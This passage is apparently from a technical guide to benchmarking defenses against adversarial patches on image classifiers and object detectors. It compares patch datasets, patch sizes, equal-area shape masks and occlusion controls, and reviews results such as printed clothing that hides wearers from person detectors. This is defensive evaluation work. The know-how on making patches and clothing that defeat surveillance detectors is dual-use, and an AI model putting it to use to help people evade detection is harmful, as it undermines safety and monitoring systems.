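| GAP | 25 attack types, 9,266 images | Attack type, number of objects with a patch | One patch per object, one attack type per image |
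| REAP | 14,651 signs in 8,433 images | Sign shape, viewing angle, lighting, and any patch the tester renders | Patches lie flat on traffic signs |
| APDE | 94 patches, 94,000 images | Attack method, detector attacked, a few shapes | 416×416 images, hiding patches always on people |

#### Size

APRICOT's patches differ in size only because the photographers stood at different distances. The patch fills less than 10% of the image in 947 of the 1,011 photographs and more than 20% in only 17. Braunegg and colleagues report that larger patches fooled the detectors more often, but the "large" results for patches made to fool Faster R-CNN come from two photographs.

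Varying the camera distance is a poor substitute for varying the patch size when the patch is on an object. Moving the camera back shrinks the patch and the object together in the image, so the patch still covers about the same fraction of the object's bounding box.

Hingun and colleagues varied the patch size, testing a 10×10-inch patch, a 10×20-inch patch and a pair of 10×20-inch patches. An undefended Faster R-CNN detector missed 4.3% of signs with no patch, 15.4% with the smaller patch, 22.4% with the larger one and 50.0% with the pair. The jump to 50% could come from the doubled area or from the second patch. Adding a test with a single 20×20-inch patch, which has the same area as the pair, would help separate the two explanations.

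#### Shape

Half of APRICOT's patches are circles and half are squares. Among the patches made for Faster R-CNN, circles caused a false detection on that detector in 59% of photographs and squares in 26%. In the digital test, squares did better, with 95% against 84% for circles. The photographs don't show which shape is more dangerous, because a 10-inch circle has only 79% of the area of a 10-inch square, and because each of the 20 photographers took three patches and chose where and from what distances to photograph them, so each patch was photographed by only one person.

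Shape may also make the patches easier to find. Braunegg and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images to locate both patches and ordinary objects, and it reached an average precision of 94.3% on APRICOT. When they replaced the adversarial training patches with random noise, it reached 93.6%. A defense can therefore get close to a top score on APRICOT just by spotting colorful, busy squares or circles, so one that does well may have learned little else.

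#### Texture and photographs

Of these datasets, GAP comes closest to a planned test on unfamiliar attacks. According to *SpaNN*, it sorts its attacks into three levels by how hard they are for a patch detector to generalize to. NAPGuard was trained on the easiest level, so the *SpaNN* comparison with NAPGuard uses only the other two. The levels don't test shape, though, because NAPGuard's training patches were all rectangular, as Zheng and colleagues point out. GAP also has few images without patches, so it is a weak test for false alarms.

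A defense's results can depend as much on the photographs as on the patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard located patches with an AP50 of 99.5 on INRIA, a set of photographs of people. On four datasets with higher-resolution images, its AP50 was between 43 and 58, and it often missed the patch or drew too small a box around it. GAP and APDE both use INRIA photographs, and APDE converts every image to 416×416 pixels, so neither is likely to reveal this weakness.

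#### Perspective and lighting

REAP adjusts each patch for the angle of the sign and the light falling on it, which pasting a patch flat onto a photograph does not do. For lighting, it replaces each patch pixel value $P$ with $\alpha P+\beta$, where $\alpha$ adjusts the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness to match the sign.

Hingun and colleagues compared a simplified version of REAP with a common shortcut, pasting a patched drawing of a sign onto a background. Against an undefended Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 73.1% of the drawn signs, compared with 39.2% of the real ones. The kinds of sign that were easiest to attack also differed between the two tests. A test on drawn signs can therefore be wrong about both the overall success rate and which condition is hardest.

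One of their defended detectors, an adversarially trained DINO, missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with the small one. If they had not also tested clean images, the 1.8% would have looked excellent. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector overfitted to some of the adversarial patches. Perhaps it learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign was there, which would not help against patches that look different.

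Each photograph in APRICOT and REAP has just one camera position. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstruct a real scene in 3D from many photographs, fix a patch to an object in it and render the scene from new viewpoints. They then report the patch's operational envelope,

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

where $\theta$ is a camera position and setting, $\Theta$ is the set of those tested and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds there. In seven scenes where they also photographed the physical patch, the success rates in the renderings agreed with the photographs at a level of 99.3%, compared with 93.5% for flat pasting. Flat pasting went most wrong close up and at steep angles, where it could predict high success for a physical patch that almost never worked.

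Yuan and Zhang studied attacks, but a tester could run a defense on the same renderings. The results would cover changes in viewpoint and distance for one fixed patch. Testing a new size or shape would still require a new patch.

### How varied APDE's 94 patches are

APDE has the longest list of patches, but 88 of the 94 come from only eight attacks, which Zheng and colleagues ran on each of eleven detectors. The other six patches come from five attacks: two from AdvCloak and one each from AdvTshirt, AdvSticker, UPC and an appearing attack.

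Five of the eight attacks also come from just two methods. Three are versions of T-SEA that differ in how they update the patch, and they supply 33 of the 94 patches. Two are versions of AdvTexture, the clothing attack from the PBCAT tests. Repeating an attack on eleven detectors still produces different textures, so APDE is a broad test of texture.

The dataset is a much narrower test of shape. Zheng and colleagues included AdvCloak, AdvSticker and UPC to test other shapes, but these account for only four of the 94 patches: two rectangles, a circle and a dog. A defense with an AP50 of 0 on the circle and the dog and 80 on the other 92 patches would still average 78.3. A tester should therefore report the unusual shapes separately, as Zheng and colleagues do when they compare shapes.

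The standard split into 56,400 training and 37,600 test images also needs care. Those totals correspond to 600 training and 400 test images per patch, so a defense using this split would mostly be tested on new photographs containing patches from its training set.

### Retraining with two attacks left out

To test how defenses handle unfamiliar patches, Zheng and colleagues retrained three of them on APDE without any AdvCloak or AdvTshirt patches. The three were Segment and Complete, which is Liu and colleagues' find-and-erase method; Ad-YOLO, which adds a "patch" class to an object detector; and NAPGuard, which is a separate patch detector. The table gives AP50 for people before and after retraining. The second column is the mean over five attacks that were in the training data.

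| Defense | Five known attacks | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.17 → 71.29 | 34.27 → 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 8.19 → 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.21 → 73.16 | 50.21 → 70.89 |

After retraining, Segment and Complete improved greatly on AdvCloak, doing almost as well against this held-out attack as against the known ones. Ad-YOLO, trained on the same dataset, reached a similar score on the known attacks but remained about 52 points worse on AdvCloak. Training on varied patches can evidently help a lot against new ones, but how much it helps depends on the defense, and this difference did not show in the scores on known attacks.

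Zheng and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.09 points across all 21 combinations of defense and attack, including both known and held-out attacks. The mean gain is 9.6 points on the known attacks and 28.7 on the held-out ones. Segment and Complete's 67-point gain on AdvCloak accounts for about a fifth of the total, and without it the overall mean would be 12.5.

The two held-out attacks are only partly new. They use different methods from the training attacks, and AdvCloak's patches are rectangles. But like most of the training patches, their patches hide the person they sit on. Zheng and colleagues also optimized them on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, detectors that the training attacks covered. The experiment therefore supports a claim about new attack methods in a familiar setting, but it doesn't test unfamiliar locations or a planned range of sizes.

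Zheng and colleagues also compared APDE with older datasets as training material. Training on GAP raised Segment and Complete to 63.19 on AdvCloak and 45.06 on AdvTshirt, a smaller improvement than training on APDE gave. Training on APRICOT made NAPGuard worse, with AP50 falling from 52.21 to 43.85 on AdvCloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 on AdvTshirt. They attribute APDE's advantage to its more diverse patches. That is plausible, but APDE also has about ten times as many images as GAP and 93 times as many as APRICOT, and APRICOT's patches were made for a different goal. Isolating the effect of diversity would require training on equal numbers of images, with patches made for the same goal.

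After a defense is retrained on APDE, most of the dataset can no longer test it on unfamiliar patches, because the defense was trained on those patches. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt remain held out, but a developer who also trains on them, or uses the defense's scores on them to choose between versions, needs new patches for the final test.

### Where these datasets fit in a test

Ready-made patches are most useful for quick screening. ImageNet-Patch needs no optimization, only 50,000 classifications per model, so a developer can compare several designs before running stronger attacks. A poor score is informative because an attacker who knows the defense could use the same patches or find better ones. If accuracy drops sharply with a fixed 50×50 square, the developer can fix that weakness first.

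A good score is much weaker evidence. Hingun and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained detectors with transfer patches and with patches optimized for each individual sign:

| Defended detector | Best transfer patch, ASR | Patch made for each sign, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| YOLOF | 13.5% | 28.2% |
| DINO | 0.4% | 2.7% |

In every case, the best transfer patches succeeded less than half as often as the patches in the right-hand column. Each patch in that column was made for a single sign as well as for the detector under test, so not all of the difference comes from transfer. Still, a test with only transfer patches would have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

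The datasets also work well as regression tests, which check whether a software change has broken something that used to work. The images are always the same, so if robust accuracy falls after an update, the update is a more likely cause than a different set of patches. With 5,000 photographs and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for a single patch is about 0.7 percentage points. More photographs would reduce that error, but the test would still cover only ten patches, so even a precise score is weak evidence of how well the defense would handle an eleventh.

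A developer who tests a defense on the dataset after every change and keeps the version that scores best should list the dataset in the known set and save other patches for the final test.

A fixed dataset can't show how well a defense works against an attacker who adapts to it, or against patch sizes and shapes that the dataset doesn't contain. Its patches can still save some work in testing these cases. Pintor and colleagues suggest using them as starting points for other attacks, and a tester could continue optimizing them against the defended model. This should be easiest for 50×50 squares. For another size or shape, the tester should also start some runs from random noise, in case the existing pattern leads the optimizer to a weak patch.

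## Choosing patch sizes

A 50×50 patch covers much more of the image in some datasets than in others, so a tester needs a common scale before choosing patch sizes. For classifiers, that scale is the area fraction, which equals $(s/S)^2$ for a square patch of side $s$ in a square image of side $S$.

| Patch (pixels) | Image (pixels) | Area fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50×50 | 224×224 | 4.98% |
| 25×25 | 224×224 | 1.25% |
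| 10×10 | 224×224 | 0.20% |
| 8×8 | 32×32 | 6.25% |

The 8×8 patch has the fewest pixels of the four but covers the largest share of its image.

A patch's area depends on the square of its side, so a small patch covers much less of the image than its side suggests, and the percentage is easy to get wrong. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* gives the right percentages for the two larger ImageNet sizes but says a 10×10 patch covers barely 2% of the image, when it covers about 0.2%. A patch covering 2% would measure about 32×32 pixels. *CertMask* (2025) certifies ImageNet classifiers against patches of 1%, 2% and 3%, so a reader who trusted the wrong figure could think a 10×10 patch falls in the middle of that range.

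A patch size given as a percentage also needs a stated denominator, such as the image's width or area. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) varied one patch from 10% to 30% of the image's width. In a widescreen (16:9) frame, a square patch with those widths covers 1.8% to 16% of the area.

### Area fractions on an object

For detectors, the patch's share of the whole image can be misleading. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with a patch covering 1% of the image. In their COCO test images, 47.2% of the objects were smaller than that, as were 9.7% of those in VOC, another photograph dataset. A 1% patch can therefore hide a distant person completely but may cover only part of a sleeve on someone close to the camera. Dividing the patch's area by the area of the object's bounding box distinguishes these cases.

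Many person-hiding attacks set the patch's side to a constant $c$ times the diagonal of the box. If the box has width $w$ and height $h$, the patch's area is $c^2(w^2+h^2)$. Dividing by the box's area $wh$ gives

$$\frac{c^2(w^2+h^2)}{wh}=c^2\left(r+\frac1r\right),\qquad r=\frac hw$$

With $c=0.2$ and a standing person whose box is 2.5 times as high as it is wide, the patch covers $0.04\times2.9$, or 11.6%, of the box. Making the patch's side 1.5 times as long multiplies its area by 2.25, so it covers 26.1% of the box.

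The formula is also a quick way to check published sizes. Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on general objects with $c=1/(5\sqrt2)$, or about 0.14, and gave the patch's area as 1% to 5% of the box. But $r+1/r$ is never less than 2, so the patch covers at least 4% of any box, and 5.8% when $r=2.5$.

Other papers use a different rule. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, set the side to $a$ times the shorter side of the box, which gives an area fraction of $a^2/r$ if $r$ is the longer side divided by the shorter. In their main experiment, $a$ was 0.5. The two rules agree fairly well for people standing up and poorly for everyone else:

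| Aspect ratio $r$ | Side = 0.2 × diagonal | Side = 0.5 × shorter side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 2.5 | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

The diagonal rule gives a long, narrow box a relatively larger patch, and the other rule gives it a smaller one. Neither rule produces a single area fraction for a whole dataset, so a tester should calculate the fraction for every test object and report the median, the range and the rule.

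### A size sweep against feature clipping

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test of how patch size affects feature clipping, Yu and colleagues' method of shortening unusually long feature vectors. They started with the patch size from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which introduced printed patches for hiding people. The side of that patch is 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. Zhang and colleagues lengthened the side in steps to 1.5 times its original length, which increases the patch's area from about 12% to 26% of a standing person's box.

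At each size, they tested a Faster R-CNN detector with feature clipping on three kinds of patch: random ones, ones optimized on the undefended detector, and adaptive ones optimized on the defended detector. They also tested the undefended detector on the patches optimized on it, so that each detector was tested against an attack designed for it.

The defense looked useful at the usual patch size, where the defended detector had an AP50 of at least 53% against every kind of patch and the undefended one had 37.3%. Larger patches made for the undefended detector still left the defended one above 60%. But the adaptive patches quickly became more effective as they grew. At 1.5 times the usual side length, the defended detector did no better against its adaptive patches than the undefended detector did against patches made for it.

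This failure appears only when the tester both increases the patch size and optimizes the patch against the defense. Testers commonly skip one of these steps. One who used only the standard size would have reported a gain of about 16 points, and one who tried every size but reused patches made for the undefended detector would have concluded that the defense works throughout the range.

The sweep covers one defense, one detector and one set of photographs, so other defenses may fail at a different size or not at all.

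### Adversarial clothes against nine defenses

A board covering a quarter of someone's body is awkward to carry, so Zhang and colleagues used clothing to cover a large area. They optimized the pattern of a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person, using 376 photographs as backgrounds, and tested it on 130 other photographs. They then ran it against nine defenses on Faster R-CNN. One was adversarial training that used faint noise over the whole image rather than patches.

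As a control, Zhang and colleagues also dressed the model in a random pattern. The undefended detector had an AP50 of 88.52 on this clothing and 0.03 on the optimized clothing, so it missed people because of the optimized pattern, not because the clothes covered them. A pattern made for the undefended detector reduced AP50 to 5.32 or less for seven of the nine defenses. Adversarial training and feature clipping held up better, so they optimized new patterns against each of these two defenses, and another against both defenses and the undefended detector together. The table gives AP50 for each pattern.

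| Detector | Random pattern | Made for undefended | Made for adversarial training | Made for feature clipping | Made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.52 | 0.03 | 4.40 | 1.94 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 93.72 | 62.65 | 5.97 | 69.12 | 11.08 |
| Feature clipping | 89.05 | 7.59 | 22.30 | 0.91 | 3.71 |

With adversarial clothing, the adversarially trained detector had an AP50 of 62.65 when the pattern was optimized on the undefended detector, but only 5.97 when the pattern was optimized on the adversarially trained detector itself. Adversarial training would have looked like a good defense if the test had used only transfer patches. The clothing was the same size in both tests, so a tester who gets a good result on large patches should check which detector they were optimized on.

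Zhang and colleagues also had the patterns printed and sewn into real clothes, and filmed two people turning around in them. The next table gives the ASR in percent, where lower is better for the defense.

| Defense | How it works | Clothes made for undefended detector | Clothes made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | Trained on whole-image noise | 5.5 | 64.8 |
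| Feature clipping | Shortens long feature vectors | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| LGS | Smooths abrupt pixel changes | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| IDBD | Removes disordered regions | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| Segment and Complete | Finds and erases patches | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| APE | Finds and clips unusual features | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| Jedi | Finds disordered regions and repaints them | 78.9 | 87.5 |
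| NAPGuard | Finds patches | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Clothes made specifically for the adversarially trained detector hid the wearer from it in 76.6% of frames. Every rate in the experiment is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each test used about 128 frames. Differences of a few percentage points between defenses could so be due to chance, but the jump from 5.5% to 64.8% is too large for that.

Segment and Complete and NAPGuard had exactly the same rates as the undefended detector on all four sets of printed clothes. Both were trained on square or rectangular patches, and they apparently erased nothing on the filmed clothing that affected detection.

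These results don't isolate the effect of size, since clothing also differs from a square patch in shape and texture. The controlled sweep is better evidence that size matters by itself. Clothing is a useful extreme case because people can wear it and it covers far more of a person than the patches most defenses were built for.

The videos also show why a tester should report patch sizes in pixels as well as area fractions, since only the size in pixels changes as the wearer walks away from the camera. In the distance test, the undefended detector missed the wearer in about 99% of frames on average, with little change between distances. Against LGS and UDF, the ASR dropped sharply, especially beyond six meters, so a patch with the same area fraction was much more effective close up.

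### How large is too large

Any detector will miss a person if the patch covers enough of them. Testing unoptimized patches of increasing size shows the size at which this starts. These occlusion controls can be random patches, like the ones Pintor and colleagues used, or plain gray or white ones.

Thys and colleagues included a noise control in their original test. Recall was 100% without a patch, because they used the detector's own output as the correct answer. It fell to 87.1% with a noise patch and 26.5% with the best optimized patch, so about 13 of the 74 lost points came from placing any noisy square on the person. They ran this comparison at only one patch size, though, and noise is likely to account for a larger share of the loss as the patch gets larger.

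Liang and colleagues build the control into their score. They first place a gray patch on every person and keep only the set $G$ of images in which the model still finds the person. They then calculate

$$\mathrm{cASR}=\frac{\text{images in }G\text{ where the optimized patch hides the person}}{\text{all images in }G}$$

Suppose a detector finds 100 people without a patch, 60 of them with a gray patch, and only 15 with an optimized patch, all among those 60. The ordinary ASR is 85%, but that includes 40 people whom the gray patch also hides. Subtracting the control's 40% leaves 45%, which understates the pattern's effect because only 60 people are left for it to hide. The conditional rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%.

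Even with this score, not every patch size is worth testing. If the gray patch leaves only ten people detectable, each one counts for ten points, and those ten are probably unusually easy to detect. The tester can set an upper limit by running the control on the undefended model at increasing sizes and stopping when the model has lost a fixed share of its clean score, such as 20%. The share is a judgment call, but the tester should choose it before running any attacks. Results at larger sizes can still be useful if the report labels them as mostly the effect of occlusion.

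Testers should set the size limit on the undefended model, because a defense can lower accuracy by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' control, the undefended detector had an AP50 of 88.52 on random clothing, but the Segment and Complete defense lowered it to 48.46, perhaps by erasing harmless clothing. A tester who set the limit on the defended model would have mistaken this drop for ordinary occlusion and tested a smaller range of sizes. Running the control on the defended model as well reveals such failures. Both noise and plain gray are worth trying, since a defense that targets busy texture may erase the noise and ignore the gray.

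The limit will also differ between tasks, so no single percentage can be the standard. People in random clothing were easy to detect even though it covered most of their bodies, perhaps because clothing keeps a person's outline. A square board with the same area would hide arms and legs, so a board might reach the limit at a much smaller size. Under the diagonal rule, a patch at 1.5 times the usual size is already wider than the box if the box's height is more than about 3.2 times its width.

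### Spacing the sizes

Testing several patch sizes may add little if the sizes are close together. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defense for vision transformers, was tested against single patches of 40×40, 45×45 and 50×50 pixels, which cover 3.2% to 5.0% of a 224×224 image. Its reported robust accuracy on ImageNet was between 77% and 79% against three attacks. These results provide little evidence of how it would perform against a patch covering 1% or 10% of the image.

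*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests a much wider range of sizes, varying the patch's side from 16 to 112 pixels in steps of 16, or from 0.5% to 25% of the area of a 224×224 image. These steps change the area unevenly, since the first quadruples it and the last increases it by only 36%. Multiplying the side by about 1.4 each time would double the area at every step and spread the same number of tests more evenly over small and large patches.

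For the developer in the earlier example, who trained a classifier defense on squares with sides of 30 and 60 pixels, a grid could look like this:

| Side (pixels) | Share of a 224×224 image | Position relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4% | Far below |
| 21 | 0.9% | Below |
| 30 | 1.8% | Smallest training size |
| 42 | 3.5% | Between the two training sizes |
| 60 | 7.2% | Largest training size |
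| 64 | 8.2% | Just above |
| 85 | 14.4% | Above |
| 120 | 28.7% | Far above, if the control allows it |

Performance on the two training sizes is the baseline for measuring the generalization gap, which is the difference between performance on known and held-out patches. The 64-pixel patch breaks the doubling pattern to test whether the defense has learned a limit on patch size.

Zheng and colleagues found that defenses locate small patches less accurately. A find-and-erase method could therefore miss a patch that is smaller than those it was trained on but still strong enough to fool the model. These smaller sizes are easy to neglect in testing because larger patches usually do more harm.

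How small the test patches should get depends on the undefended model. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) first measured how large a patch an attacker needed. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 pictures of clothing, it tried every position and counted an attack as successful if any position produced the target label. A 4×4 patch (2.0% of the picture) succeeded on 27% of images, a 5×5 patch (3.2%) on 50% and a 6×6 patch (4.6%) on 60%. If an attack at some size barely affects the undefended model, a high score for the defended model at that size is not evidence of protection. Testing one such size is enough to check that the defense doesn't make things worse.

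As patches get larger, the attack may level off before occlusion becomes a problem. The size test in *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) measured attack success on a detector relative to white patches of the same size and position. Success stayed at or below 50% for patches smaller than 60×60 pixels, passed 90% at 100×100 pixels (5.8% of the image), and rose only slightly beyond that. The test used only eight images, so these sizes are approximate. Sizes on such a plateau would give nearly the same result on the undefended model, but a defended model may still get worse there, which is a reason to keep at least one of them.

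A grid with doubling steps can also miss a sudden failure. Feature clipping lost all its advantage while the patch's area grew by a factor of 2.25, little more than one step. If two neighboring sizes give very different results, the tester should add a size between them. Liang and colleagues tested four scales, from 0.25 to 1.0 times the shorter side of the box, and found that attack success generally, but not always, rose with size. So even similar results at two sizes don't guarantee similar results at the sizes between them.

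### Optimizing a new patch for each size

Testing different sizes by resizing one patch can be misleading, as Niederhut (2023) shows in *Area is all you need*. Niederhut optimized one patch at 30% of the size of a person's bounding box and another at 20%, both against the detector YOLOv2, and printed each on two T-shirts, at about 35×25 cm and 25×19 cm. The table gives the ASR in videos of one person wearing the shirts.

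| Size during optimization | Printed large | Printed small |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the box | 43% | 22% |
| 20% of the box | 0% | 2% |

A shirt with a checkerboard pattern had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. A patch optimized at the larger size hid the wearer in 43% of frames, but someone who tested only an enlarged copy of the second patch would have concluded that large patches are harmless.

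On the small shirts, the patch optimized for the smaller size did far worse than a shrunken version of the larger one, so the usual advice to optimize at the test size does not always produce the strongest patch. Niederhut suggests that the optimizer may have trouble finding useful gradients (the directions in which to change each pixel) when the patch is very small. The result could also come from an unlucky run, since there was only one patch per optimization size. At each test size, a tester should therefore optimize several new patches, try resized patches from other sizes, and keep the strongest. A new optimization can also start from a resized patch.

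*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its size experiment is a good example of both scaling and optimization. The main tests use 50×50 patches, but for the size experiment the researchers generated patches covering 2%, 4%, 8% and 10% of the camera view. The robots failed more often as the patches grew.

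A tester also has to decide whether larger patches should contain more detail. To separate the effect of area from the effect of extra color values, the tester can optimize a 30×30 pattern while displaying it at 60×60, so that each value fills a 2×2 block. If this coarse patch works as well as a fully detailed 60×60 patch, the larger area explains any advantage over a 30×30 patch.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the pattern resolution at 300×300 in their sweep, but larger patches may still have shown more detail. On a person whose box measures 100×250 pixels, the smallest patch is about 54 pixels wide and the largest about 81. Shrinking a 300×300 pattern to those sizes leaves the larger patch with more than twice as many pixels, so some of its advantage could come from finer detail.

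Another of Niederhut's experiments suggests that area can matter a great deal even without more values to optimize. Niederhut optimized a small square that repeated across all of a person's clothing. The resulting shirt had an ASR of 89%, roughly twice that of the best single patch. For the main test, a patch should have as much detail as an attacker could print and the camera could capture, because a real attacker has no reason to use less. The version with fixed detail is worth adding when the defense fails at a larger size and the developer wants to know why.

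## Choosing patch shapes and the number of patches

Replacing a 50×50 square patch with a 50×100 rectangle changes its shape but also doubles its area, so a failure could come from either change. Adding a second 50×50 square causes the same problem. Area is likely to have the larger effect in such comparisons. Niederhut concluded from the T-shirt experiments that total area explained more of a patch's success than the size used during optimization.

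Even a small difference in area can obscure the effect of a patch's shape. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) tested a defense trained on squares against lines, diamonds, parallelograms and rectangles. All had the same number of pixels as the training square, except for some rectangles that had slightly more. Rectangles and lines caused the largest losses, but the paper attributes the rectangles' result mostly to their extra pixels.

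The solution is to keep the total area fixed while changing the shape or number of patches, and to vary the area in a separate size test. Equal areas also give the attacker the same number of color values to choose, at three per pixel (7,500 for 2,500 pixels).

### A set of masks with equal area

Each of these six masks covers about 5% of a 224×224 image:

| Mask | Dimensions in pixels | Total pixels |
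|---|---|---|
| Square | 50×50 | 2,500 |
| 1:4 rectangle | 25×100 | 2,500 |
| Disc | Radius 28.2 | 2,501 |
| Eyeglass-like frame | Two 45×35 rings, 10 thick, joined by a 10×10 bridge | 2,500 |
| Two squares | 35×35 each | 2,450 |
| Four squares | 25×25 each | 2,500 |

The tester draws the disc by marking every pixel whose center lies within 28.2 pixels of a chosen pixel's center. The pair of squares covers 2% fewer pixels than the other masks, which slightly favors the defense. Two 35×36 rectangles would come closer, with 2,520 pixels.

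The large square, the rectangle and the four small squares consist of the same four 25×25 blocks, arranged two by two, in a row or spread apart. If a defense handles the large square but fails when the blocks are spread apart, the tester can separate them a few pixels at a time to find the distance at which it starts to fail.

Splitting a patch while keeping the total area fixed also makes each piece smaller. A defense trained on 50×50 squares might miss a 25×25 square because of its size, even if it can handle several patches at once, so the tester should also try a single 25×25 square. If the defense finds that one reliably but fails on four, the number of patches is the more likely cause.

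The rectangle and the frame are difficult for find-and-erase defenses for different reasons. The rectangle is twice as long as the square, so an eraser of a fixed size may leave its ends uncovered. The frame has two openings, and a box drawn around it contains 3,500 pixels, 40% more than the patch itself. A defense that erases the whole box removes the attack but also some of the picture.

The tester should optimize new content for each mask. If a mask has several patches, the tester should optimize them together, each with its own pattern. Each mask also needs its own gray or random control, because masks of equal area can hide different things. For example, a strip across a face may cover both eyes, while a square of the same area covers one cheek.

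The masks also work for detectors. If they cover 10% of a person's 100×250-pixel bounding box, the rectangle laid sideways would span the full width of the box.

An attacker can optimize a patch's shape as well as its content. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (2023) did this for patches that hide pedestrians in infrared images. With neither the shape nor the location optimized, the ASR fell to 0%. An attacker can also optimize the texture of printed patches, so their shape may matter less. A tester can approximate a shape-optimizing attacker with less compute by trying all six masks on every image and counting the defense as successful only if it withstands them all.

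### Early tests on unfamiliar shapes

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether training a classifier on rectangles prepares it for attacks with other shapes. For each training image, they searched for the location where a gray rectangle most impaired the classifier, then optimized adversarial content inside that rectangle.

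One study trained face classifiers on 100×50 or 70×70 rectangles, which cover about 10% of a 224×224 image, and tested them on adversarial eyeglass frames covering 6.5%. For traffic signs, it trained classifiers on 10×5 or 7×7 rectangles in 32×32 images and tested them on small rectangular stickers on a stop sign.

The frame and sticker tests both used a new shape, and the sticker test also changed the number of patches. The frames covered about a third less area than the training rectangles, and both attacks used a mask fixed in advance. Good results therefore support a claim about these two attacks but don't isolate the effect of shape.

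After 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, an undefended classifier recognized 25% of the 40 stop signs, while the best classifier trained on rectangles recognized 90.5%. The best classifier trained on whole-image noise reached 42.5%. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, reached 62.5%.

However, 90.5% is the highest result among 16 training settings. The lowest was 71% and the average was 81.5%. A developer who hadn't seen the sticker results should expect a result closer to the average, which is still well above those of the other defenses.

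Wu and colleagues also compared training on two shapes of nearly equal area, a 10×5 rectangle (50 pixels) and a 7×7 square (49 pixels). They describe the square as significantly more effective against the stickers. With their slower, exhaustive location search, training on squares averaged 85.8% and training on rectangles 78.0%. With a faster search, the averages were 82.0% and 80.3%. Each stop sign counts for 2.5 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that squares are better for training.

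A further experiment with faces is a reason to test shapes at more than one area. It used square patches of increasing size against classifiers trained on the two rectangles, both with the exhaustive search. The table gives robust accuracy in percent:

| Training rectangle | Patch covers 15% | Patch covers 20% | Patch covers 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100×50 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| 70×70 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |

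At 15%, the two classifiers look equivalent. At 20%, the one trained on the long rectangle is 18 points better, and at 25% it is 20 points worse. Shape may not explain these gaps, because switching to the faster search raised the 70×70 model's accuracy at 20% from 63.2% to 92.2%. Differences between training runs can evidently be as large as the apparent effect of shape, so a tester who compares training shapes should train several models on each.

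For this experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the round sticker of the original patch attack with a square. They expected the change to make no practical difference but didn't test this.

Liu and colleagues came closer to an equal-area design when they tested Segment and Complete, a defense trained on square patches, on rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses. Each shape had approximately as many pixels as a square with sides of 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels. They used the same detector, adaptive attack method and random placement for every shape.

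Liu and colleagues report strong robustness against all five new shapes, even though the completion step assumes a square. This is good evidence that a defense trained on squares can handle other solid shapes. They used only one patch per image and no shapes with openings, so they did not test frames or groups of small patches.

### What APDE's shape table can support

In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues tested nine defenses on patches of different shapes. Of those not described earlier, PAD looks for regions that don't match their surroundings, DIFFender uses an image-generating diffusion model to find and repair patches, and Z-Mask covers pixels that cause unusually strong activity in the network. The table gives AP50 for people, with the name of each attack in parentheses.

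| Defense | Square (T-SEA) | Circle (AdvSticker) | Dog (UPC) | Cartoon (LAPs) | Rectangle (AdvCloak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 48.89 | 40.42 | 52.36 | 54.20 | 4.17 |
| PAD | 79.85 | 78.58 | 84.19 | 85.28 | 59.04 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.21 | 61.35 | 69.38 | 64.54 | 18.29 |
| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 75.49 | 74.09 | 77.36 | 52.21 |
| DIFFender | 57.35 | 62.74 | 67.28 | 61.02 | 27.40 |
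| NutNet | 81.94 | 83.12 | 82.83 | 83.42 | 64.14 |
| LGS | 67.30 | 56.27 | 71.56 | 65.69 | 30.56 |
| Z-Mask | 73.35 | 70.52 | 70.06 | 64.23 | 42.07 |
| Jedi | 62.98 | 69.24 | 67.24 | 64.37 | 35.24 |

Higher scores are better here because the patches are meant to hide people. The caption of the published table incorrectly states that lower is better, so a reader who trusted it would think Segment and Complete's 4.17 was the best result.

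All nine defenses did worst on the rectangle, but the cause may be the attack rather than the shape. Each shape comes from a different attack, and AdvCloak, which produced the rectangle, may be the strongest of the five. The table also has no row for an undefended detector, so it doesn't show how much each defense helped. If the undefended detector had an AP50 of 30 on the square and 5 on the rectangle, for example, NAPGuard would add 48.5 points on the square and 47.2 on the rectangle, which is almost the same protection.

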